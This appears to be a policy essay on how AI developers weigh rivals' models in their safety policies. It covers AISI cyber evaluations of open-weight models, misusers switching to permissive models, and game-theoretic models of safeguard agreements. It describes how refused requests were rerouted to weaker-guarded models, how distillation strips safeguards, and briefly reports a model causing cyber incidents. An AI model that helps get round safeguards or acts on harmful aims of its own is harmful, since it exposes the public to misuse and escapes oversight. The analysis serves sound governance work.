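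One AISI test was a set of 70 short tasks on specific skills, ranging from work for a technically minded novice to work that usually requires ten years of experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best cyber models even when it was new. The estimate of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2 on both tests but understates V4-Pro's lag on the simulated attack.

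The estimate has other limits. AISI regards the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them, and they lack the active defenders an attacker would meet in a well-protected company. It made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It tested only cyber abilities and warns against drawing conclusions about other fields, so the result can't support a claim about biological weapons. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a gap of four to eight months for open models in general, but that figure comes from external data.

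The most important limit of AISI's estimate is that it rests on open-weight models catching up with closed models from February 2026 and earlier. In April, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had ever seen, and AISI says its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. So a four-month lag behind February's best model doesn't imply that open-weight models reached April's level in August.

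The next leading open-weight model did fall well short of the frontier. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11 but far behind the best US models at 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable models finished it in six and seven. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, K3 never achieved the most severe result, full control over what the target program runs, while the leading models achieved it for about 20. These results are preliminary, and the overall estimate for K3 rests on a single benchmark.

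K3 may therefore substitute well for a closed model in an attack on a small, badly defended network, but poorly in one that depends on exploiting a difficult flaw. Suppose 6 of the 9 points come from attacks for which an open-weight model is good enough, and 3 from attacks that need the best closed models. The closed companies' safeguards then don't reduce the 6 points, but nothing else prevents the other 3. A closed company with weak safeguards could claim to add nothing to those 3 only if another company at the frontier also had weak safeguards.

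If safeguards failed, such a company would not be hard to find, because the best closed models are similar in ability. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that recent gains in cyber ability are not limited to one model family. AISI found a step up in Mythos Preview and then a similar one in GPT-5.5, which was the second model to complete one of its full attack simulations.

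AISI and CAISI tested the US models with the companies' outer layer of safeguards switched off, while K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The tests therefore compared the models' abilities, not how much help a misuser could get from each. If the safeguards on the public versions of the closed models work, a misuser may get more help from K3 even though it is the weaker model.

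### Misusers who switched and misusers who stayed

The main evidence on whether misusers move from one provider to another comes from AI companies' reports on the misuse they have caught, since tests of ability can't show this. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator and notes that misusers may use different models at different stages of their work. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that Anthropic had recently flagged a group that OpenAI disrupted. Another group used ChatGPT to research phishing automation that it wanted to run on DeepSeek's model.

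Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the clearest case of substitution. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Claude isn't available. The platform's developers had set it up to send requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, but the operator regained access within days. The developers then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models from the start. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, but the case is very close to the pure weakest-safeguard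 model, because the platform found a permissive AI model and switched to it on its users' behalf.

Commercial intermediaries can make switching models easier for criminals in the same way. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* describes Xanthorox, an underground service that its sellers advertised as their own private AI for producing malware. Google found that it ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini. A customer of such a service doesn't need to know which model has the weakest safeguards, because the seller has an interest in finding out. Price is unlikely to deter people either. By AISI's figures, one long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

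Running an open-weight model privately is harder than using it through an online service. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer. But Moonshot also offers K3 as an online service, so only a misuser who wants to avoid being watched needs to run it privately.

Another case fits less well with the idea that users can easily switch to another company's model. Anthropic found a researcher outside the US who was planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Its classifiers blocked this kind of work on the stronger Claude models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of the weakest ones over several weeks. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given. If switching were always easy, the researcher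 would probably have moved to a more capable model elsewhere. Anthropic can't see what the researcher did on other companies' models, and it has an interest in concluding that its safeguards worked. Still, the case shows that users don't always leave when a model refuses them, and that those who stay may get less help.

Some criminals also work hard to get access to the best closed models. A Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal, which it never achieved, was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Other groups steal customers' access keys and either sell them or use them for their own attacks. These thefts suggest that free open-weight models are worse for the purpose, but they don't prove it, because stolen keys also save criminals money and hide their identity. The attempt to reach an unreleased model is better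 evidence, because even a group that only wanted to resell the access would need buyers who valued it.

These reports don't show what share of misusers would switch. They cover people the companies caught, and Anthropic writes that it chose its cases because they were notable, not typical. The reports probably leave out misusers who gave up after one refusal and those who went straight to an open-weight model. The 20% in the worked example could be much too high for an organised group with its own software developers and much too low for a novice acting alone.

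The last-in share may also be flawed because it takes rivals' models as given, when they may depend partly on the company's own. *Distillation* means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic accuses seven laboratories based in China, including Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of covertly distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. In Anthropic's own experiments, a model trained this way could gain dangerous abilities in biology or cyber even when the exchanges contained little on those subjects, and Claude's safeguards did not carry over.

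If Anthropic's accusation about distillation is right, a company that releases a well-guarded model may help create the weakly guarded substitute that later makes its own share of the risk look like zero. Anthropic has a commercial reason to make this accusation, and it doesn't estimate how many months distillation saves the laboratories that use it. Without that estimate, it is unclear whether the correction to the last-in share would be large or trivial.

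### The value of a delay

Safeguards can reduce risk even if every misuser eventually finds a substitute. Suppose a new generation of closed models introduces a dangerous ability, all the frontier companies guard it well, and an unguarded open-weight model with the same ability appears six months later. From then on, misusers add 9 points of risk a year, as before, but the six-month delay avoids about 4.5 points. The same happens with each new generation as long as open-weight models stay six months behind.

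AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Suppose defenders need six months to find and repair the worst flaws, and the repairs lower the added risk from 9 points a year to 6. If attackers have the ability from the start, the added risk over two years is 13.5 points, with 4.5 during the repairs and 9 in the eighteen months after them. (Adding the points is a slight simplification.) If attackers get the ability six months later, the repairs are already finished and the total is 9. If defenders would not have made the repairs at all without early access to the closed models, the gap lowers the total from 18 points to 9.

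The benefit depends on how quickly defenders can work. Four to seven months may be enough for a software company to fix a serious flaw and for most of its customers to install the update. That is a short time for a hospital or power company with old equipment that is hard to replace, and shorter still for developing a new vaccine. AISI's estimate covers only cyber, so it is unknown whether defenders against biological attacks have even that long.

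All of this delay disappears if one company at the frontier releases the new ability without safeguards on the first day. A company whose rivals have already done so can truthfully say that its safeguards would delay nothing. But when a company reaches a new ability first, no rival offers a substitute yet, and its last-in share is the whole 9 points until one does. The leading company's claim to a small share is therefore the least credible until rivals catch up.

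Delays for individual misusers are shorter but may still help. Someone who meets a refusal has to find and set up another model, and may give up or attract attention in the process. Anthropic discovered a political influence campaign in Kenya after OpenAI shared a tip about repeat offenders on its own platform, so a misuser's activity with one provider can lead to a ban by another. This kind of detection fails when misusers move to a company that doesn't monitor use or run an open-weight model on a private computer, so strict safeguards may push the most determined misusers out of sight. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, but the ban came too late to stop the system because it was already running on local models.

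## How developers' safety policies count their own share

A developer that thinks its own share of a risk is small may see little point in paying for safeguards that its rivals lack. Its safety policy determines whether it can act on that view. Some policies contain a marginal-risk clause, which lets the company consider rivals' models when it decides which safeguards to apply or whether to go ahead with a model. Williams and colleagues found such provisions in at least six of the thirteen frameworks that developers had published by October 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its clause, so the count holds only for that month.

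A company can compare its model with rivals' models when it decides whether its model has crossed a capability line, when it chooses safeguards for a model that has crossed, or when it decides whether to continue despite high remaining risk. If it makes the comparison during the first decision, it may never have to declare its model dangerous. By the later decisions it has already declared the crossing, so outsiders can see what it is using the comparison to excuse.

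### Anthropic's exception from 2023 to 2025

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state whose reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI would help to prevent. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards would have fallen far short of that description. In such an emergency, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case publicly as far as possible.

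Version 2, from October 2024, set a much lower bar in a footnote. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the 2026 rewrite, the footnote applies if another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards because the "incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would also acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The footnote is part of the rule for amending the policy. Under that rule, the board of directors approves changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body.

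Anthropic assumed that a rival's carelessness would make Anthropic's own share of the risk small, and the footnote didn't require it to check. For misuse, the assumption may be roughly right if attackers know about the rival's model and can easily switch to it. But the footnote also applied to the thresholds for automated AI research, where one of the dangers is a model that pursues goals of its own. A rival losing control of its model doesn't make Anthropic less likely to lose control of its own, so Anthropic's share of that risk needn't be small.

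Version 2.2 was otherwise strict. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic couldn't apply them at once, the company had to find interim measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would replace the model with a less capable one or, if the problem was the security of the weights, delete them. It would also pause training any equally capable model until its security met the standard. Anthropic expected to need the harsher measures only rarely, because interim ones were available.

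### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because overall risk depends on several developers, which creates a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. It also said its previous policy had committed it to reducing absolute risk regardless of what other developers did, which is true of that policy's main text but leaves out the footnote.

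Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic doesn't commit to following the recommendations if other developers don't. The difference between the plans and the recommendations is small for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections or use better ones, and it expects to meet the standard it recommends for the industry continuously, though it doesn't guarantee this.

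The difference between what Anthropic recommends for developers and what it plans to do itself is much greater for AI that could automate the work of large research teams. It recommends that a developer show that neither a team backed by a leading state nor an insider as senior as the chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, tests of the models' behaviour and reports with external review, but does not promise that these will be enough.

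Version 3 of the policy is stricter in one respect than the footnote it replaced. The footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its ASL-3 safeguards if a rival was careless, but Anthropic now plans to keep those safeguards as a minimum whatever its rivals do. It can still amend the policy.

Rivals now matter mainly when Anthropic decides whether to continue in spite of a high risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, keeps the February wording of these clauses. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk even if their marginal contribution is fairly small. Suppose it finds that the risk "imposed industry-wide by AI systems such as ours" is high, and justifies continuing partly by marginal risk. It must then also explain:

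- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors,
- how that comparison affected its risk assessment,
- what benefits, if any, come from continuing, and
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to continue, the board and the Trust must also approve it explicitly. A partial role leads only to the additional explanations, so GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the approval requirement too broadly when it applies it to decisions "partly" based on marginal risk. Anthropic doesn't define when a role becomes major.

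Relying on marginal risk doesn't trigger an external review either. Anthropic must arrange one only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and is so heavily redacted that outsiders couldn't judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the Trust can also request a review of any Risk Report.

A footnote defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risks of Anthropic's systems are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems. A rival's risk is unavoidable for Anthropic only if nothing Anthropic does can change it. Yet Anthropic hopes to spread its recommendations partly by setting an example, which assumes that rivals respond to what it does. And if Anthropic is right that other laboratories distil Claude, some of the risk it would treat as unavoidable comes partly from its own releases.

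### One policy with several baselines

Anthropic decides whether a model reaches the threshold for novel weapons by comparing it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The company may consider rivals' current models when it decides whether to continue. A model could far exceed the threshold against the 2023 baseline but add almost no risk to a world that already has rivals' current models. This division is probably the best way to use both baselines, provided the company reports both results.

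Anthropic added the 2023 comparison for novel weapons after version 3.0, but dropped its baseline for known weapons. Version 2.2 used the online resources of 2023 as that baseline, and version 3.4 names none. The recommended industry standard doesn't name a baseline either. It calls for a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. If the baseline included rivals' unguarded models, a poorly guarded model could meet this standard.

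For weapons, Anthropic measures the difference that AI makes, but for automated research it also considers whether overall AI progress is accelerating. Under the rule in place since July, a model doesn't cross the research threshold if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI tools. For example, if AI tools kept the rate of progress steady when it would otherwise have halved, progress would be twice as fast as without them, but Anthropic wouldn't count a crossing. Its reason is that the trend might continue instead of accelerating.

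### When Anthropic still promises to wait

In an appendix to version 3 of its safety policy, Anthropic commits to delaying development or deployment in two situations, both involving models past the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, delaying if necessary.

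The promise about having a lead makes sense for misuse, because misusers have no substitute for the leading company's model. The same is true when a company is first to reach a new level of ability in biology, but the promise doesn't cover that case. The promise to match careful competitors fails if even one competitor is careless. If each of four competitors independently had an 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, there would be a 41% chance that all four could.

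Anthropic's safety policy doesn't require it to delay if one careless competitor is close behind. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate. In version 3.4, it writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, which still leaves the decision to the company.

### How other developers count rivals

OpenAI's clause is closer to Anthropic's old footnote but has more conditions. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a "High" or "Critical" system without comparable protections. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the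 other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

These conditions rule out some of the weakest arguments. A rival merely close to a threshold isn't enough, and OpenAI has to consider whether its own change matters. The requirement to stay more protective also keeps any company following the rule from falling below the least careful one, but it allows a large drop. If a rival blocks 40% of dangerous requests and OpenAI blocks 95%, OpenAI could fall to 45% and still be more protective. OpenAI would then need to show that this didn't meaningfully increase the risk, and Williams and colleagues doubt that the assumptions behind such a claim usually hold. The clause also covers AI self-improvement, where a rival's recklessness does little to reduce the danger from OpenAI's own systems.

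In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that some mitigations lose much of their social value unless developers adopt them broadly. It presented these mitigations as recommendations for the industry and added that its own adoption might depend on whether other organisations adopted them too. This reasoning is sound for misuse, because most of the benefit may come only when the last company adopts a safeguard, but it is much weaker for accidents, which one company can reduce alone. The clause also does not specify how many others must adopt a measure, so it is hard to predict what Google DeepMind would do if only some did.

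Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 reserved the top risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Meta would stop developing such a model if it couldn't reduce the risk. Suppose that Meta finishes a model a week after a rival releases an equally dangerous one. Meta's model has a last-in share of zero because the rival's model already enables the same scenario. It therefore can't reach the top level, even though it is as dangerous as it would have been if Meta had finished first.

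Microsoft and Amazon do something similar in a milder form, since their baselines move with the tools already available. When a rival releases a stronger model, Microsoft's or Amazon's next model has to be more helpful to cross the line, and neither company has to announce an exception. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to admit publicly that they were relying on rivals, which is a significant advantage of their approach because outsiders can then dispute the argument.

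| Policy | Where rivals' models count | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Loosening restrictions in an extreme emergency | Consult governments and make its case publicly where possible |
| Anthropic, 2024–2025 | Lowering required safeguards | Acknowledge overall risk and press for US regulation |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Continuing despite high risk | Publish the comparison; get board and Trust approval if it plays a major role |
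| OpenAI, April 2025 | Lowering required safeguards | Confirm the rival's release, judge the effect, announce the change and stay more protective |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Adopting some of the mitigations | The clause names no procedure |
| Meta, February 2025 | Reaching the top danger level | Nothing extra, because the model stays below the level |
| Microsoft and Amazon, 2025 | Crossing the capability line | Nothing extra, because the model stays below the line |

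### The February 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic first applied its new approach in its *Risk Report* (February 2026). It rated the risk from automated research as "very low". It rated the risks of sabotage by its own models and of the production of known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel weapons as low but with substantial uncertainty. For known weapons, it gave marginal and absolute risk the same rating.

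But Anthropic defines absolute risk in an unusual way, as the risk there would be across the industry if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. This differs from aggregate risk, because other developers may be less careful. In the earlier example of unequal safeguards, attackers using company A's model would add 3 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack, but they all prefer company E's unguarded model, which adds 9. By Anthropic's definition, A's absolute risk is 3 points, because that would be the total if every company were like A. Its marginal risk is zero. Company A could truthfully report both figures while society faced an added risk of 9 points.

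Anthropic gives a reason to think this gap exists. It writes that many well-known jailbreaks can get past the refusals of most current AI models unless classifiers like its own protect those models. A low rating for an industry of Anthropic-like companies may therefore be a poor guide to the actual industry.

The definition also affects when the marginal-risk clause applies. If aggregate risk is high only because other developers are careless, Anthropic can rate the risk from systems "such as ours" as low, and it doesn't have to give the additional explanations or get the special approval. That is reasonable if the clause is meant to limit excuses, since Anthropic isn't using its rivals' carelessness to justify its own. But the clause doesn't ensure that the public learns when aggregate risk has become too high.

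Anthropic's case for a low rating on known weapons depends mainly on its safeguards. Anthropic assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so the most dangerous jailbreaks are those that work across many questions without making the answers much worse. It pays up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak of this kind, and an average of more than 100 hackers a month had taken part in the program since May 2025. Anthropic had not learned of any publicly known jailbreak of this kind in that time. It had found some privately, and admitted that fixing them took longer than it had hoped.

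Anthropic concluded that its best-protected models might have reached the known-weapons threshold, but that its safeguards met the standard it recommends for the whole industry. It judged that continuing passed a "societal cost-benefit test" because doing so let the company keep doing beneficial work, though it cautioned that the effects of accelerating AI progress were hard to analyse. Given these findings, it did not need to justify a high risk by pointing to its rivals, so the conditions that require board and Trust approval weren't met. It expected its argument for continuing to rely more on the benefits of its position at the frontier if risks rose.

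After examining the case on automated research with access to non-public material, METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report doesn't adequately support its rating of "very low" risk. A company can therefore avoid the marginal-risk clause with an absolute rating that a well-informed outsider finds unconvincing, though METR's conclusion doesn't show that the risk was high.

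### The August 2026 Risk Report

The next report appeared on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that its models act on harmful aims of their own, from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It had no plan to release a stronger internal model it called Model 2, but it wasn't slowing development broadly.

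The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) attributes the higher rating mainly to the UK AI Security Institute's tests, described in the section on accidents. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 events the institute identified. A marginal-risk argument would not help here, because a rival's dangerous model doesn't stop Mythos 5 from attacking someone.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's August report again covers both absolute and marginal risk. He reports that Anthropic's arguments pointed to a "very low" misalignment risk, but that the company chose "low" because its uncertainty had grown. The Trust could have requested an external review but had not done so.

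Axios reports that Anthropic still considered the risk of the most serious harms from its models low. If its absolute ratings are also low, the August report, like the February one, didn't need the special approval. The approval route would then remain untested, and nobody would know how sceptical the board and the Trust would be of a marginal-risk argument from Anthropic's management.

The August report also shows how much an absolute rating depends on safeguards working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats for eleven months. This doesn't mean that any contractor wanted help with a weapon. But the filters are central to Anthropic's case that the risk from known weapons is very low, so a long gap in them weakens that case, whatever rivals are doing.

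Neither report lists cyberattacks among its main threats, which Mowshowitz finds odd, and Version 3.4 has no capability threshold for them. Anthropic's marginal-risk clause therefore doesn't cover cyber, where the company would have most reason to use it because the evidence that misusers can substitute one model for another is strongest there.

### The dispute over the rewrite

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended version 3 when the company published it. He argued that a safety policy works well when it sets demanding goals that a company can reach, and cited protection against jailbreaks as a success. When the required safeguards are out of reach, he argued, a strict policy can give the company an incentive to conclude that its model hasn't crossed the line. He also doubted that pausing alone would do much good while competitors continued.

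The argument about incentives is plausible. If it is right, ratings should become more candid once a high rating no longer forces a pause. The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August although its own arguments supported a lower one. But METR found the February rating for automated research poorly supported, and a company has commercial and political reasons to prefer low ratings even without the threat of a pause.

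GovAI sees the Risk Reports as an improvement because they let Anthropic signal that it considers industry-wide risk unacceptably high, even if it decides to continue. That would have been much harder to admit under a policy that permitted only acceptable risks. GovAI also criticises Anthropic for dropping the commitment to pause, and warns that small increases in risk can accumulate.

The example in which 20% of misusers don't switch companies shows how small increases in risk would accumulate. Suppose four companies have perfect safeguards and a fifth has none, so the added risk is 7.56 percentage points. One of the four drops its safeguards and adds 0.36 points, which it calls too small to matter. The other three then do the same for the same reason, and the total reaches 9 points. If an attack would kill 100,000 people on average, the four decisions together add 1,440 expected deaths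 a year.

None of the clauses prevents this. OpenAI's condition limits the size of each increase, as OpenAI judges it, but not the combined increase across several companies. Anthropic's clause refers to the absolute level of risk, and a high level leads to more disclosure and, in some cases, board and Trust approval. But Anthropic names no level at which it would have to stop regardless of what its rivals do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

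The footnote let Anthropic lower the required safeguards if a rival was careless enough, so the old commitment was never a firm guarantee. The larger change is to the default. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to pause or restrict a model it couldn't adequately protect, unless it amended the policy to make an exception. Under version 3, it may continue unless one of the situations in the policy's appendix applies or it chooses to stop.

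## The collective-action problem, compared with emissions and commons

When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, it justified the freedom to continue by describing AI risk as a collective action problem. The term covers any situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each party has a reason not to. Two different situations fit that description. In the first, a company gains by weakening its safeguards whatever its rivals do, so it has a reason to break any promise and someone has to enforce an agreement. In the second, a company prefers to keep its safeguards as long as it trusts its rivals to keep theirs, so checking that everyone does may be enough.

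### Two games with five firms

Suppose five firms can each save $300 million a year by weakening a safeguard. Each weakening costs every firm, including the one responsible, $100 million a year, perhaps through lost public trust, tougher regulation or damage from an accident. A firm that weakens its safeguard is therefore $200 million a year better off, whatever the others do. But if all five do it, each saves $300 million and loses $500 million, which leaves it $200 million a year worse off than if none had. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which everyone ends up worse off when each player makes the choice that is best for itself.

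The incentives change if the saving stays at 3 but a single firm's weakening causes the whole loss of 5 to every firm, with no further loss if others follow. No firm wants to weaken first, because it would save 3 and lose 5. Once one has weakened, the other four have already lost 5, and each can save 3 by following. This is an *assurance game* with two stable outcomes, in which either all five hold firm or all five weaken.

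| Other firms that weaken | Prisoner's dilemma: hold firm | Prisoner's dilemma: weaken | Assurance game: hold firm | Assurance game: weaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 | −5 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | −5 | −2 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 | −5 | −2 |
| 4 | −4 | −2 | −5 | −2 |

In both games, every firm ends up at −2 if all of them weaken their safeguards, so an observer who sees five firms with weak safeguards can't tell which game they are in. But the remedies differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm gains 2 by weakening even when it is certain its rivals will keep their safeguards. A conditional commitment, a promise to keep a safeguard if the others do, is therefore not credible by itself. A penalty of more than 2 for breaking it would make it credible.

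In the assurance game, a firm wants to keep such a promise as long as it trusts the others to keep theirs. Weakening gives it −2 whatever the others do, while keeping the promise gives it 0 if all four others keep theirs and −5 if any of them doesn't. Keeping the promise is therefore better if the firm thinks the chance that all four will do so is above 60%. If it judges each rival separately, it needs to be about 88% confident in each one, or about 94% if there are ten firms in the game. Inspectors who confirm what each firm is doing could provide that confidence without fining anyone.

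Repetition can also sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that all five firms will permanently weaken their safeguards as soon as one of them cheats. The cheat gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year, which is a bad deal for any firm that values next year's money at more than half of this year's. But this works only if the others notice the cheating and one year's advantage isn't enough to win the market for good. The punishment is also weaker safeguards at every firm, so the public would bear much of the harm. OpenAI's clause on careless rivals has the same drawback.

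Accidents mostly resemble the prisoner's dilemma, because each firm's carelessness adds a separate risk. The firm that has the accident probably bears more than an equal share of the damage, and if it expects to lose more than 3 by weakening its safeguard, it will keep the safeguard out of self-interest. Misuse of substitutable models is closer to the assurance game, because a single unguarded model may give attackers everything they need. If some misusers stay with their usual provider, misuse is a mixture of the two games, because each firm that weakens its safeguard then adds a little more risk.

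Neither game includes the harm to the public, which can be far larger than the harm to the firms. If each weakening harms every firm by only 0.5 but the public by 20, all five firms can weaken and each still gain 0.5, while the public loses 100. The firms then have no collective-action problem among themselves and no reason to want an agreement. The assurance game has a similar result if a disaster harms each firm by 2 instead of 5, since even the first firm to weaken then gains. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* quotes Shantanu Jain, who works at OpenAI, as writing that companies and countries have an interest in accelerating as hard as they can, even if humanity would do better with a slower pace. If he is right about the companies' interests, an agreement that served only those interests could still be much too weak.

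### Pastures, emissions and AI models

The best-known illustration of the prisoner's dilemma is *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), by the ecologist Garrett Hardin. A herdsman who adds an animal to a shared pasture keeps all the proceeds, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin saw pollution as the same problem in reverse, since a polluter puts something into the commons instead of taking something out. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and legal limits.

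Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that many communities had avoided this tragedy for centuries without selling the land or handing it to the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The official who fined violators kept half the money. Villagers could count cows easily, and they all suffered if the grass ran out.

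AI developers differ from herdsmen and from countries that emit greenhouse gases in several ways that matter for an agreement. One is how individual contributions combine. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about the same amount wherever it comes from, so a country that halves its emissions halves its contribution. The total risk of accidents at AI companies is also roughly the sum of each company's risk when those risks are small, but the risk of misuse depends mainly on the least guarded capable model.

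Measurement is a greater obstacle. Governments can estimate emissions from the amount of fuel a country burns, but AI risk has no comparable unit. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a unit for ability. According to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), he wants developers to agree on limits that they won't cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The limits would rest partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (such as a word or part of one), with lower scores being better. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figures on a logarithmic scale, with GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appearing below 0.8.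 Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he hasn't said where the first limit should be.

The figures aren't yet comparable between companies. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) explains that OpenAI measured them on a fixed sample of its own internal code. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) adds that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers their score per token and makes them look closer to any fixed limit. If one model splits the same text into 10% more tokens than another that predicts it equally well, a score of 0.80 becomes about 0.73, a drop almost as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Developers could fix this by measuring per character on a shared text. Perplexity would still not capture abilities that come from step-by-step reasoning,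 as Pachocki acknowledges. It also doesn't measure safeguards, so although it could support a limit on ability, it can't measure any developer's share of the risk.

Only a few companies lead in AI, whereas nearly 200 countries take part in climate negotiations, and a small group can reach an agreement and notice cheating more easily. But an AI agreement also has to include every developer. An agreement covering 90% of the world's emissions would achieve most of what a full agreement could, while an agreement on AI misuse that left out one of ten equally capable models might achieve very little.

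The harm to outsiders is more like that of emissions than that of a village pasture. Herdsmen who ruin their pasture suffer the loss themselves, but much of the damage from greenhouse gases falls on future generations and countries that emit little. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in a late 2025 survey of 272 AI experts. They assigned the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks to developers and governance bodies, but considered users and the general public the most vulnerable. They also ranked competition among developers and states near the top of 24 risks. On average, they estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years if current practices continue. These results are expert opinion, not measured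 frequencies, but they give little support to the idea that companies will be careful because they would suffer most.

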